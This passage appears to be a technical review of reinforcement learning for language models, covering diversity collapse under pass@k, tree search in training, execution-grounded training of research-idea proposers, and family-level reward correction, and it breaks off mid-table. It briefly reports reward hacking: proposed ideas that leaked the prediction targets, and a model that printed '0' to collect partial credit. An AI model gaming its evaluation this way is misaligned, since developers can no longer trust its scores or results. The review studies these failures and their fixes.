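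Lower entropy only partly explains why the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model at large k. A gap remained when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's.

### One format out of several

Qwen's pretraining data is not public, so it is hard to trace where the surviving behaviour came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, on open data. The data included three sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are programs, each set in its own style, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on grade-school problems and tracked which format the models used.

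A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within its first pass over the training questions, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. By the end of training, pass@64 had fallen slightly.

The winning format was usually the most accurate one, but not always. In one pretraining mixture, 62% of the model's answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used TinyGSM, yet training converged on TinyGSM. After the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but training converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and final accuracy was lower. With fixed success rates, the first section's formula for changing shares predicts convergence on TinyGSM in this second case, because it always favours the most accurate option in the end.

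A stronger KL penalty preserved some ordinary-language answers and kept pass@64 stable with little loss of accuracy. In Yue and colleagues' setting, however, adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and sharply lowered pass@128. The penalty therefore does not reliably preserve the range of problems a model can solve.

These formats differ partly in presentation, so *Echo Chamber* is stronger evidence that training amplifies one existing habit than that it makes problems unsolvable. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counted the questions for which a model produced a verified correct answer only before training or only after it. Across the paper's benchmarks, the first group was larger. In some models, token entropy rose while the variety of final answers fell.

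### Lucky guesses

Guessing can also raise scores when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such successes inflate the starting models' scores. It proposes another measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct.

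They also explain why rewarding only final answers should improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share c of the answers to a problem has correct reasoning, the average advantage under GRPO is proportional to (1 − c)(α − β) for correct reasoning and to −c(α − β) for flawed reasoning. Updates therefore favour correct reasoning on average, although individual lucky guesses also earn rewards. The argument fails on problems where a bias from pretraining makes flawed reasoning more likely than correct reasoning to reach the right answer.

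Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model kept a clear lead under the new measure up to 1,024 attempts. It had little or no advantage on two easier benchmarks or on Minerva. A smaller language model checked the reasoning in each answer several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its verdicts by hand.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that a starting model might reach correct answers by guessing. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school math problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In a similar check on AIME problems, the starting model had sound solutions for five of six. The starting models also overtook the trained models on coding tasks, where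 guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

Lucky guesses therefore explain some, but not all, of the crossovers on short-answer tests. The coding evidence is also mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a separate project, AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead at large k on a coding benchmark.

### Longer training with resets

Another reply, which motivates ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), is that the early experiments stopped too soon and used too few kinds of problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that the KL penalty against a fixed reference model can grow large enough after a few hundred steps to suppress useful updates. ProRL mainly works by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model, which resets the penalty to zero, and clearing the optimiser's memory of past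 updates.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe the recipe in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following, over eight successive runs that took about 16,000 GPU hours in total. Scores on a coding benchmark dropped sharply when they just extended the first run, whereas a reset let the model keep improving. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers between the required tags, and the model often made little progress on the harder kinds of puzzle.

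These are pass@1 results, so they show that resets can prolong learning but not that they increase the range of problems the model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Resets also remove a safeguard, because the new reference policy no longer pulls the model back towards solution routes it had lost before the reset.

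### Gains and losses on individual problems

A falling average can hide problems that the model has learned to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracks each problem while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over 7,500 problems. Of 976 problems in three held-out benchmarks, the starting model solved 711 within 256 attempts. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 problems it had originally missed, but could no longer solve 152 of the original 711.

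Some of these changes are noise, because the model may solve a difficult problem once in one test and never in the next. But retesting an unchanged model would produce about as many gains as losses on average. The imbalance is also large among the clearest cases, with 32 of the lost problems solved at least five times before training and only three of the gained problems solved that often afterwards.

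The effect again depended on the stage of training. After two passes, the model had gained the ability to solve 70 problems, but it later lost the ability to solve many of them. Between passes 6 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

According to the study, this happens because most updates go to problems that the model can already solve within 256 attempts. To test this, one training run used only problems on which all eight rollouts had failed. It raised pass@256 above the starting level on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from groups in which every answer is wrong, so this run gave each wrong answer a fixed penalty. The penalties don't show which answer is right, but they take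 probability away from the wrong answers the model keeps giving, and some of that probability can shift to a rare correct one.

A refined method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to those with four or more. The table shows pass@256 alongside results for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm.

| Benchmark | Starting model | REINFORCE | Boundary Gating |
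|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method mostly kept the model from losing the ability to solve problems, rather than helping it solve new ones. Its gain on AIME was three problems out of 30, and its pass@1 on the first two benchmarks was about two percentage points lower than that of the best alternatives. All this evidence comes from one model and one training set, with a single run per method. Still, it suggests that the range of solvable problems shrinks largely because of which problems the updates use and how long training continues, both of which developers can control.

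### Rewarding a group for one success

Training can also target pass@k directly by scoring k answers together. The group earns a reward of 1 if at least one answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. An answer then affects the group's reward only if the other k − 1 answers are all wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Multiplying by the k answers gives the gain in pass@k per unit increase in p:

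k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

The table applies this to the starting model in the two-problem example.

| Objective | Weight on problem 1 (p = 30%) | Weight on problem 2 (p = 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@8 | 0.66 | 6.0 |
| pass@64 | about 0.00000001 | 4.9 |
| pass@256 | almost zero | 0.008 |

Pass@1 training gives equal weight to an equal improvement on either problem. Pass@8 training gives about nine times as much weight to the harder problem, and pass@64 training gives almost none to the easier one. At k = 256, even the harder problem counts as nearly solved, so the weight moves to still harder problems. A larger weight does not help the model find a first success, though, because a group with no correct answer gets zero reward under any of these objectives.

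If the group is drawn as one coordinated set, the answers can also cover different approaches. Eight independent attempts with a 10% success rate each include at least one success 57% of the time, but the figure would be 80% if no two of them ever succeeded together. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with a planner that writes k different outlines and a second model that turns each outline into a full solution. Only the planner is trained, and its reward depends on whether any of the k solutions is correct.

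On five mathematics benchmarks, the trained planner raised pass@64 by up to 13.4 percentage points over independent sampling, compared with up to 6.7 for an untrained one. The researchers used base models as planners because models trained for reasoning tended to commit to one strategy and start solving the problem, which made them poor planners.

Pass@k does not depend on how many different routes lead to the answer, so eight copies of one correct solution receive the same reward as eight different ones. Once a problem's success rate is high, its weight is close to zero, and nothing in the reward preserves the remaining routes.

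This matters most when a problem has several valid answers. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as finding every three-dimensional structure that fits the given evidence. They trained models without answer keys, first by rewarding whichever answer was most common. On the structure task, an eight-billion-parameter model recovered only 9% of the valid answers, even with an added term that encouraged varied reasoning. In several versions of the task, accuracy was nearly perfect even though the models kept giving one dominant answer.

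Their remedy has the model check each distinct answer and rewards accepted answers more the rarer they are. In the strongest form, if one accepted answer appears six times in a group of eight and another appears twice, each copy of the first receives a reward of 1.33 and each copy of the second receives 4, so each distinct answer receives 8 in total. With a milder version, the model recovered 57% of the valid structures. On a separate mathematics benchmark, the remedy raised a smaller model's recovery from 34% to 44%, still below its level before training.

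### Tree search inside training

All the methods so far depend on complete answers sampled from the model. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a tree search inside RLVR training. The root of the tree is the problem to be solved, and each branch adds a step of reasoning. The model proposes several next steps and continues until it reaches an answer or a depth limit. A verifier scores the answer +1 or −1.

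The search passes that score back along the path, giving more of it to later steps. On a ten-step path to a correct answer, the second step receives 0.2 and the ninth receives 0.9. If a step has already led to a correct answer, later failures do not make its value negative.

DeepSearch chooses where to branch in two ways. Among steps with the same parent, it favours a high average value or few visits, much as AlphaZero does but without the prior. To decide where to expand next, it compares all the unexpanded steps in the tree instead of walking down from the root. Each gets the score

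λ₁ · tanh(Q) + λ₂ · H + λ₃ · √(d / D),

where Q is the value of the parent step, H is the model's entropy there, d is the depth and D is the maximum depth. The three λ constants set the balance. This lets the search leave a branch that looks good locally and return to a promising step elsewhere.

Searching every problem would take too much compute, so DeepSearch first samples four solutions to each and keeps only the problems where all four fail (a success rate below 25%). It trains on paths from the search tree, using the step values to assign credit within each solution. If the search finds no correct answer, it trains against the wrong answer the model was most confident in, which worked better than picking a random wrong answer or the least confident one. When the search solves a problem that the model still can't solve reliably, DeepSearch stores the solution and mixes it with fresh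 attempts in later rounds, so it doesn't have to search that problem again.

The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time. Its training took less than a fifth of the GPU hours of extended training without tree search. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so this comparison covers only the compute used after that point. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the model can solve a wider range of problems. The search can combine steps into solutions that ordinary sampling would rarely complete, but the model still generates every step. The search has no counterpart to AlphaZero's root noise, which can promote a move however low the network's prior for it.

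By mid-2026, tree search was an established research topic but not part of standard training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) lists it among the main exploration methods, alongside temperature, entropy bonuses, rewards for novelty and ordering problems by difficulty. But the paper finds that GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that learns a value estimate, still dominate, and that methods built mainly on learned values remain largely unexplored. AlphaZero's network could evaluate an unfinished game, whereas DeepSearch gets its values from completed answers. A language model that reliably evaluated unfinished reasoning could search far more branches with the same compute.

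## Research ideas rewarded by running the experiments

Testing an idea for improving machine learning usually means running an experiment, whereas a program can check a mathematics answer in a moment. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ideas and an automated executor turn them into code and run them. They then used the measured results as rewards to train the model. During training, the average result improved but the best did not, and on one task the proposals converged on two simple ideas.

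### The executor and its two tasks

The executor takes a batch of ideas in ordinary language and returns a score for each. For every idea, a coding model reads the baseline program and writes ten candidate edits in parallel. If an edit cannot be applied to the existing files, the coding model gets the error log and can revise the edit up to twice. The first edit that applies goes to a scheduler, which finds free GPUs, and a worker then runs the experiment. The edit may still contain a bug, and the executor does not try to repair it if the program crashes.

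The pretraining task starts from nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models. People compete in a public contest based on it to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Si and colleagues instead fixed the training time at 25 minutes and used one divided by the final loss as the reward. The baseline program reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307.

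The post-training task starts from a program that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Training time is again fixed, and the reward is the model's highest validation accuracy during the run. The baseline reaches 48.0%, for a reward of 0.48.

Any idea was allowed, from a new learning rate to a new architecture, which made cheating possible. During early work on the pretraining task, some ideas changed the network so that it had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. To prevent this, Si and colleagues froze the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token at a time in the final test. For the post-training task, they put the validation code in a file that the executor could not change.

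### Higher average reward, no better best reward

Si and colleagues also trained the proposer, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO. Each task had a single prompt containing the baseline code and a request for improvements, so GRPO compared all the ideas in a batch as one group. A pretraining batch had 128 ideas and took 1,024 GPUs to run all at once, while a post-training batch had 256 ideas and took 256 GPUs. Each rollout consisted of the model's reasoning followed by its idea, but the executor received only the idea. An idea that failed to run earned a reward of zero.

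| Task | Epochs (one batch each) | Mean reward at the start | Mean reward at the end | Best reward in each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 68 | 0.194 | 0.246 | No upward trend |
| Post-training | 40 | 0.253 | 0.343 | No upward trend |

The flat best reward matters because the aim is to find one breakthrough idea rather than many safe ones with a high average, as Zitong Yang, one of the study's two lead authors, writes in the thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026). The thesis's main text presents a search method that leaves the proposer unchanged, and Yang moved the reinforcement learning to an appendix.

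Even the rise in mean reward may not reflect better ideas. Si and colleagues describe the pretraining gain as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. Each figure is one divided by the mean reward, which includes zeros from failed runs. If every run that finished had only matched the baseline, the mean rewards of 0.194 and 0.246 would imply that the share of ideas that ran successfully rose from 63% to 80%. The same calculation for post-training gives a rise from 53% to 71%. More reliable execution could therefore explain the whole increase on both tasks, even if no idea beat the baseline. Some of the increase may also have come from a drop in the number of ideas that ran but made the model worse.

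### How failed runs favoured simple ideas

During the first 20 epochs, Si and colleagues sorted the ideas in each batch by the length of their reasoning. The 30% with the longest reasoning consistently ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. They think longer reasoning tends to produce more complex ideas, which the coding model is more likely to implement incorrectly. Those ideas receive zero reward, so GRPO lowers the probability of the entire rollout, including the reasoning. The proposer then reasons less and suggests simpler changes, which run more often and receive higher rewards.

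The rest of the training record fits this account. Reasoning became much shorter on both tasks, while the ideas stayed about the same length. In earlier work on mathematics and coding, such as DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning had made reasoning longer. Most of the failed ideas that Si and colleagues examined from other models involved complicated changes or software that the executor could not install.

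Si and colleagues hypothesize that long reasoning is linked to complex ideas. Their limit of 8,192 tokens per rollout could also have caused part of the pattern, because a rollout that reached the limit before stating its idea would have given the executor nothing to run.

The table below shows the size of the penalty for failure, using the success rates estimated above to calculate the advantages that GRPO would assign in the first batch. Its last row uses the best result that Si and colleagues obtained on each task with stronger models.

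| Outcome | Pretraining reward | Pretraining advantage | Post-training reward | Post-training advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 0 | −1.31 | 0 | −1.06 |
| Run matches the baseline | 0.307 | +0.76 | 0.480 | +0.95 |
| Best known result | 0.318 | +0.84 | 0.694 | +1.84 |

On the pretraining task, the best known idea would get only about 10% more reinforcement than an idea that ran but improved nothing. It would have to run successfully 96% of the time to get as much reinforcement on average as a harmless change that always ran. On the post-training task, where good ideas stand out more, the best known idea would have to run successfully 69% of the time.

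### Convergence on two ideas

On the pretraining task, the proposer converged on two changes. One replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, both standard ways to rescale the signals inside a network. The other keeps an exponential moving average of the model's weights during training and uses the averaged weights for the final test. These two changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 by epoch 68.

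This required only a small advantage in each epoch. The ratio of these two ideas to all the others grew about 20-fold over 68 epochs, an average of 4.5% per epoch.

The EMA was a useful idea. Si and colleagues also ran a search with three leading models of the time, and the best pretraining recipe from each included one. But those recipes combined it with changes to the architecture, the learning rate or both, and the trained proposer had largely stopped suggesting anything else. The number of ideas per batch other than its two most common ones fell from 77 to nine. If each of those other ideas had a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, the chance that a batch contained at least one would have fallen from 54% to 9%.

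### Fast programs and partial credit

Running time can create a similar bias. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to write programs for Kaggle data-science competitions. Their system updated the model as results arrived, without waiting for slow programs to finish. If the model is equally likely to write two kinds of program, but one takes a minute to run and the other ten, the fast kind supplies ten times as many results and has ten times the influence on training. On one text-classification task, the model converged on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored higher.

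Yang and colleagues stopped the model from favouring fast programs by multiplying each update by the program's running time. Si and colleagues had largely avoided the problem by giving every experiment the same training time.

Yang and colleagues also gave partial credit to programs that failed late. A complete failure scored −10, and each completed stage, such as loading the data or training a model, added 0.1. A separate copy of the original model inserted the progress messages, so the model writing the programs could not earn credit just by printing them. Partial credit helps a weak model learn to write working programs, but it would do less for risky research ideas, because a program that completed all five stages and then failed would still score about −9.5, far below any working program.

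Partial credit can also become a target in itself. *Agnostics* (2025) trains models to write code in less common programming languages, and one of its experiments gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but gave the wrong answer. The model learned to collect this reward with programs unrelated to the problem, such as ones that printed "0". On Si and colleagues' pretraining task, the incentive to propose something that merely runs is much stronger, since an idea that changes nothing receives 96% of the best known reward.

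### Narrowing that a perfect executor would not prevent

An executor that never failed would remove the bias against ideas that are hard to implement, but training on average reward would still favour the kinds of idea with the best average, as in the three-direction example. Si and colleagues' search with the three leading models shows this conflict on the pretraining task. They sorted the ideas into hyperparameter tuning, which only changes existing settings, and algorithmic ideas, which require new code. The averages below (lower loss is better) include only ideas that ran, because a failed run has no loss.

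| Model | Tuning, average loss | Tuning, best loss | Algorithmic, average loss | Algorithmic, best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, tuning ideas did better on average, but the best algorithmic idea was at least as good as the best tuning idea. Training a proposer on the mean would therefore push it towards tuning even if every program ran. The conflict was weaker on the post-training task, where Opus's algorithmic ideas had both the higher average and the higher best accuracy, while Sonnet's tuning ideas led on both.

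The range of proposals also narrows in other research systems, for reasons that a better executor might not fix. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that proposals for editing training code came to repeat the same kinds of change even though nobody retrained the proposer. In *REI* (2026), a more accurate verifier made the narrowing faster. A later section covers *REI* and its correction by method family.

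One way to measure the two effects separately would be to train a proposer without running its ideas. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) rewards the proposer using a frozen language model's prediction of how much each proposal would improve the result. Coding errors then cannot directly reduce the reward, although the predictor may have its own biases. Comparing such a proposer with one trained from the same starting model on actual experimental results would show how much of the narrowing came from failed runs.

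### Three attempted fixes

Si and colleagues tried three changes to the training, all on the post-training task. They stopped each one early because the first epochs showed no clear gain.

The first added to the prompt a random selection of ideas and results from the previous epoch. This varied the prompt and gave the proposer evidence about what had worked, but rewards did not improve significantly.

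The second added a reward for the length of the whole rollout, capped at 0.3. Reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. The bonus rewarded more text without requiring a better idea. Its cap was also higher than the mean reward of 0.253 at the start of the main run, so if it also applied to failed runs, a long rollout with an idea that did not work could have scored above that average.

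The third penalized ideas for their Jaccard similarity to ideas from the previous epoch. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in both together. Similarity between epochs stayed steady and reward generally rose, though not much faster than in the main run. Because the penalty compares only wording, steady similarity is weak evidence that the proposer kept exploring different methods.

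These trials were brief and don't rule out any of the three approaches. The count of the two dominant ideas comes from the pretraining task, and Si and colleagues don't report trying the fixes there. A few epochs also wouldn't show whether a fix prevents a collapse that develops over dozens of epochs.

### Searching with frozen models

In the same study, an evolutionary search produced much better ideas without training the proposer. Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each had a separate run, in which the model both proposed ideas and wrote the code for them. The first batch contained only new ideas, and each later batch had two parts. For one part, the model was prompted with earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and told to propose variants that combined their strengths. For the other, it was prompted with a random sample of earlier ideas and told to propose something completely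 different. The two parts were equal in size at first, and the share of variants grew in later epochs.

| Task | Baseline | Best from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining, time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from a Stanford course whose students worked on the same problem with the same time limit. The human result for pretraining was the contest record in December 2025.

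Sonnet produced the best post-training result, 69.4% accuracy, in epoch 2. It switched to a simpler policy-gradient method without GRPO's clipping or probability ratios, which worked better in this setting, and then tuned the hyperparameters precisely. Opus produced the best pretraining recipe in epoch 9. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also worked on larger models or other data. The 69.4% was also the highest score among 500 ideas tested on the same validation problems, so luck may have contributed to it.

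Using earlier results helped the search. With GPT-5 on the pretraining task, it clearly outperformed independent sampling with the same number of ideas, up to 240. But only Opus kept finding better ideas as the search continued. GPT-5 and Sonnet levelled off early, and Sonnet relied on its epoch 2 discovery in every later epoch. A frozen proposer can therefore also narrow its range of ideas, because of the successful examples in its prompt.

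The evolutionary search and reinforcement learning used different models, so the gap between their results does not measure the harm done by training the proposer. Sonnet reached 60.4% on the post-training task with 50 ideas, before any search or training, which means much of its lead over the baseline came from the model itself. The proposer in the evolutionary search also saw past results, while the proposer in the main reinforcement learning runs did not. Reinforcement learning had the advantage of testing more ideas, about 10,000 for post-training and 8,700 for pretraining, compared with 500 and 800 per model in the search. A controlled test would give a frozen Qwen3-30B and a trained copy the same executor, the same access to past results and the same number of experiments.

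### Whether to fix the objective or the executor

Si and colleagues recommend work on both the learning algorithm and the executor. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used their findings to test which direction language models would choose. The test had 80 questions based on 19 machine-learning papers. Each question gave a paper's goal and results and two possible next steps, one recommended by its authors and one from a similar paper. Eight models answered every question twice, once with the options in each order.

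The two options for Si and colleagues' study were to improve the executor so that it could implement more complex ideas, or to design better verification tasks and integrate verification more closely with the objective for generating ideas. GPT-OSS 120B chose the first, giving as its reason that training collapsed onto simple ideas because complex ones could not run reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the second. Its reason was that execution rates were already high, at above 90%, and the critical failure was that training did not improve the best ideas.

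The 90% figure is misleading here because it comes from the Claude 4.5 models proposing and implementing their own ideas on the pretraining task. If 90% of Qwen3-30B's early pretraining ideas had run to completion, their mean reward of 0.194 would imply a typical loss of about 4.6 for the finished runs, far worse than the baseline's 3.255. Failed runs were probably much more common than Opus's assumption implies, which strengthens the case for a better executor.

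A better executor alone would probably not be enough on the pretraining task, where algorithmic ideas scored worse on average even when they ran. Changing the objective alone would not be enough either, because an idea that never runs cannot earn a reward under any objective, including those in a later section that reward the best result. Counting failures as missing results instead of zeros would remove the penalty for complexity, but also the incentive to propose ideas that the executor can implement. Another option is to reward only improvement over the baseline and give zero to everything else. A failed run would then receive the same reward as a safe idea that changed nothing, and a rare success would receive a higher one.

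## Research ideas learned from code repositories

*REI*, by researchers at Alibaba and Wuhan University, uses a learned verifier instead of experiments during training. Its proposer learns from code repositories, which record what engineers changed and how those changes affected performance. Reinforcement learning again concentrated the proposals on a few method families, although the wording stayed varied.

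### Training on past changes

The researchers first fine-tuned a language model, the proposer, on past changes that had improved a system. They then trained a verifier on successes and failures to predict how useful a change would be, and used GRPO to optimise the proposer against the verifier's scores. When the system is used, the proposer writes eight ideas, the verifier ranks them and a coding agent implements the best.

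They applied the method to a company's recommender system, the Rust compiler and the nanoGPT speed contest. Si and colleagues took their pretraining task from this contest. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records in the contest's main track between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

For the contest, the researchers kept 107 ideas and used five method families: low-level system code, optimizers, architecture, attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another) and loss functions. They trained a proposer with half a billion parameters on 79 of the ideas and tested it on the other 28. Each prompt describes the current program and up to eight earlier changes, and the proposer outputs one line naming a family and a change. Ten of the test prompts come from late in the track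 used for training, and the other 18 come from a second track with a larger model.

### Varied wording, fewer kinds of idea

On the track used for training, GRPO raised the mean and best verifier scores of the eight ideas. On the other track, the mean fell slightly and the best score hardly changed.

Token entropy fell by about 8%, from 2.11 to 1.94, and three measures of variety in wording fell by 2% to 5%. The measures based on method families changed more, by 18% to 29%. The average number of families among eight ideas fell from 3.7 to 3.0, and the largest family's average share of the eight rose from 49% to 63%.

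These averages treat each prompt separately, which hides part of the narrowing. Across all 224 ideas, the most common family's share rose from 41.5% to 62.1%. The later figure is almost as high as the average share of the largest family within a prompt, so the same family must have been the largest for nearly every prompt. The proposer had also largely stopped adapting its choice of family to the program.

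Token entropy can fail to reveal that a model has collapsed onto one family of proposals. Suppose a proposal has 30 tokens with an average entropy of 2 nats each, or 60 nats in total. The choice among five families accounts for at most 1.6 nats of that. If the model always chose the same family but kept all its other variety, its average token entropy would fall by less than 3%.

The researchers also checked how often the top-ranked idea belonged to the same family as a change that the contest later accepted. They grouped families by their share of the generated ideas. GRPO raised this rate for families with at least 40% of the ideas and lowered it for all the others. In one test case, the next accepted change was an optimizer idea, a longer final phase of falling learning rates that saved 1.8 minutes, but all eight of the GRPO-trained model's ideas were about attention.

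Some families had far more training examples than others, which was one possible cause of the narrowing. But the narrowing remained much the same after the researchers rebalanced the data by family.

### Why a more accurate verifier can speed up the narrowing

Errors in the verifier were another possible cause. The researchers measured its accuracy by how often it ranked two past changes in the same order as their real gains, so guessing would score 0.5. They then added different amounts of random noise to one verifier's scores and trained a proposer with each version.

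| Verifier's ranking accuracy | Share of the most common family after training |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49.1% |
| 0.67 | 58.8% |
| 0.83 | 62.5% |

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can explain this result. Suppose attention ideas score one point higher on average than other ideas, and the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 1. Their average advantage is then also one point higher. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 leaves the average scores unchanged but raises the group's standard deviation to about 2.2, so the gap in advantage shrinks to about 0.45. Each update still pushes the policy toward attention ideas, but less than half as strongly.

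*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) derives a similar effect for right-or-wrong rewards. In its model of GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. J is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are correct, the gap is 2 with a perfect verifier and 1.2 with one that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

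The same factor sets how fast probability concentrates on the correct answer that was most likely at the start, an effect Lochab and colleagues also found. A better verifier therefore speeds up both useful learning and the loss of alternatives. As long as the verifier does better than chance, noise changes the speed of training but not where it ends. If this applies to research ideas, the proposer with the noisiest verifier would, with enough further training, have narrowed as far as the others.

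The noise experiment does not cover every way of improving a verifier. Random noise hides real differences between ideas and unfair preferences for certain families equally, so removing it reveals both. A verifier that had learned to recognise good ideas in a neglected family would change which family GRPO favours, and might slow the narrowing.

### Correcting rewards by method family

The researchers' remedy, SPOD (Semantic Prior Optimization and Debiasing), changes the rewards before GRPO uses them. It starts by putting a family tag at the front of each idea. It then uses the verifier's scores on a fixed reference set of ideas to calculate an average μ for each family, and converts the average for family c into

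φ(c) = (μ(c) − μ̄) / σ_μ,

where μ̄ and σ_μ are the mean and standard deviation of the family averages. A family whose ideas usually score well has a positive φ. The corrected reward for idea i in group G is

R̃ᵢ = Rᵢ − β · s(G) · φ(cᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the original reward, cᵢ is the idea's family, s(G) is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, and β sets the strength of the correction. The researchers used β = 1. Finally, the highest-scoring idea from each family in the group keeps its original reward.

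The following example uses invented rewards for six ideas and invented reference averages of 0.7 for attention, 0.5 for optimizers and 0.3 for loss functions. These averages give φ values of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, respectively. The group's standard deviation is 0.151, so the correction is 0.185 for attention and loss ideas.

| Idea | Reward | GRPO advantage | Corrected reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
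| Attention 1 | 0.80 | +1.28 | 0.80 (exempt) | +1.93 |
| Attention 2 | 0.72 | +0.75 | 0.535 | −0.35 |
| Attention 3 | 0.70 | +0.62 | 0.515 | −0.52 |
| Optimizer 1 | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.60 (exempt) | +0.21 |
| Loss 1 | 0.42 | −1.24 | 0.42 (exempt) | −1.35 |
| Loss 2 | 0.40 | −1.37 | 0.585 | +0.08 |

Ordinary GRPO would reinforce all three attention ideas. SPOD reinforces only the best one, more strongly than GRPO would, and makes the other two less likely. The attention family's total advantage falls from 2.65 with GRPO to 1.06 with SPOD.

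As a side effect, the correction moves Loss 2 above Loss 1, although the verifier rated Loss 2 lower. The correction is a bonus in a low-scoring family, but the family's best idea is exempt from it. Exempting the best idea only from penalties would avoid this reversal.

The correction includes s(G) because GRPO will divide by the group's standard deviation. With a fixed penalty instead, that division could produce enormous advantages in a group whose ideas all scored nearly the same. *REI* also proves that, if the exemption is ignored and the standard deviation is held fixed, the correction leaves comparisons within a family unchanged. It multiplies the part of the advantage that comes from differences between family averages by

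1 − β · s(G) / σ_μ.

In the example this multiplier is about 0.08, so the attention family's built-in lead almost disappears. If the family averages had been closer together, at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the multiplier would have been about −0.85, and the correction would have favoured the families with the lowest averages. The researchers expect the multiplier to stay between zero and one in normal use.

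A larger problem is that a family's average score reflects both the verifier's bias and the family's real quality. If attention ideas score well because they work better, SPOD reduces their lead just as it would if the verifier overrated them. Using SPOD therefore means accepting some loss of immediate reward to keep weaker families available.

### Comparison with token-level remedies

The researchers compared SPOD with several methods that act on tokens, including an entropy bonus, DAPO and STEER, which an earlier section explains. They also tested CISPO, which limits the weight of a large update but, unlike ordinary clipping, keeps every token in the update. The table gives averages over five training runs on the nanoGPT data. The figures for token entropy and for fine-tuning alone come from single runs.

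| Training | Change in token entropy | Most common family's share | Right family, top idea | Right family, any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 41.5% | 39.1% | 78.3% |
| GRPO | −8.4% | 60.8% | 29.6% | 72.2% |
| Entropy bonus | −15.3% | 63.1% | 24.3% | 73.9% |
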